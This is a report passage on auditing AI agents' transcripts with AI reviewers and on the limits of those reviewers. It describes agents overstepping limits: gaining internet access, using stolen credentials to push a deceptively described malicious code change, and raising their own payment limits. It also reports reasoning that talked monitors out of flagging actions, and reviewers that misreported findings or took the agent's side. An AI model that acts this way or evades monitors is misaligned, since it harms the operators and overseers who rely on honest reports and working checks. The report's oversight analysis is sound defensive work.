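In the largest search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is useful evidence, but a reviewer can only find incidents in the records it is given. An earlier AI-assisted search missed one of the four because it had not covered the right transcripts.

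AI reviewers don't reliably agree with human experts about where a run went wrong (Zheng and colleagues) or which problems matter most (Kirgis and colleagues). Neither study measured agreement on whether an agent had misbehaved. That judgement also depends on what the operator allowed.

The AI reviewers at OpenAI made mistakes that a careful person probably wouldn't have. One left out a large amount of data when making a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries. The reviewers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often made the most important findings hard to find. The investigators checked what they could, but admit that they had to defer substantially to the AI.

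### When the reviewer resembles the agent

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected one.

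Several copies of the same model catch fewer bad runs than the same number of independent reviewers would, because the copies can share weaknesses. If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad runs and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a weakness that every copy shares, two copies will both miss about 11%, and adding more copies can't bring that below 10%. A company would do better to use a reviewer from a different developer if it can, though models trained on similar data may still share some weaknesses.

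An agent's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer with a different job and instructions. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its old incidents, they missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because its reasoning persuaded them that the model was in a simulation. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a monitor flagged 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

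This seems to contradict Xu and Gao, whose AI judges found far more mistakes when they could read the agent's reasoning. But Xu and Gao had planted errors, and the reasoning often revealed them, whereas Claude Mythos 5 wrote a justification for what it was doing. A company could have one reviewer read the whole transcript and another read only the actions and their results, then send a person the cases where they disagree. At the insurer, the second reviewer would see an agent raise its own payment limit without reading its justification.

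### Who can check an AI reviewer

Some checks need no expertise in AI. An auditor can ask the reviewer to quote the passage behind each claim, find that passage in the original transcript and confirm that the reviewer received every file. The investigators at OpenAI tested their method for estimating when actions took place by comparing its estimates with the exact times OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions, a comparison that also needs no AI expertise.

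Checking what a reviewer has left out is harder. A claims manager could notice that a summary of the 40 payments never mentioned when the customers bought their policies, and an engineer could notice that the reviewer accepted the agent's explanation without testing it. Neither would learn much from the summary alone, so each should read some of the transcript, especially the part just before the doubtful action.

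The company also has to check the runs that the AI reviewer dismissed. If misconduct is rare, a small random sample of them will usually contain none. It is better to mix old transcripts with known answers into the runs the AI reviews, and to include some where the agent had a plausible excuse as well as some with obvious mistakes.

Outsiders can do this kind of testing before anything goes wrong. METR lists two such projects from 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research later did the same with OpenAI's system for monitoring misalignment. Both projects found new vulnerabilities.

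The insurer has only one transcript, so its engineer can read it in full and record a conclusion about the cause before asking an AI reviewer for a second opinion. If the reviewer points to a document the engineer overlooked, the engineer can open it and check whether the instruction is there.
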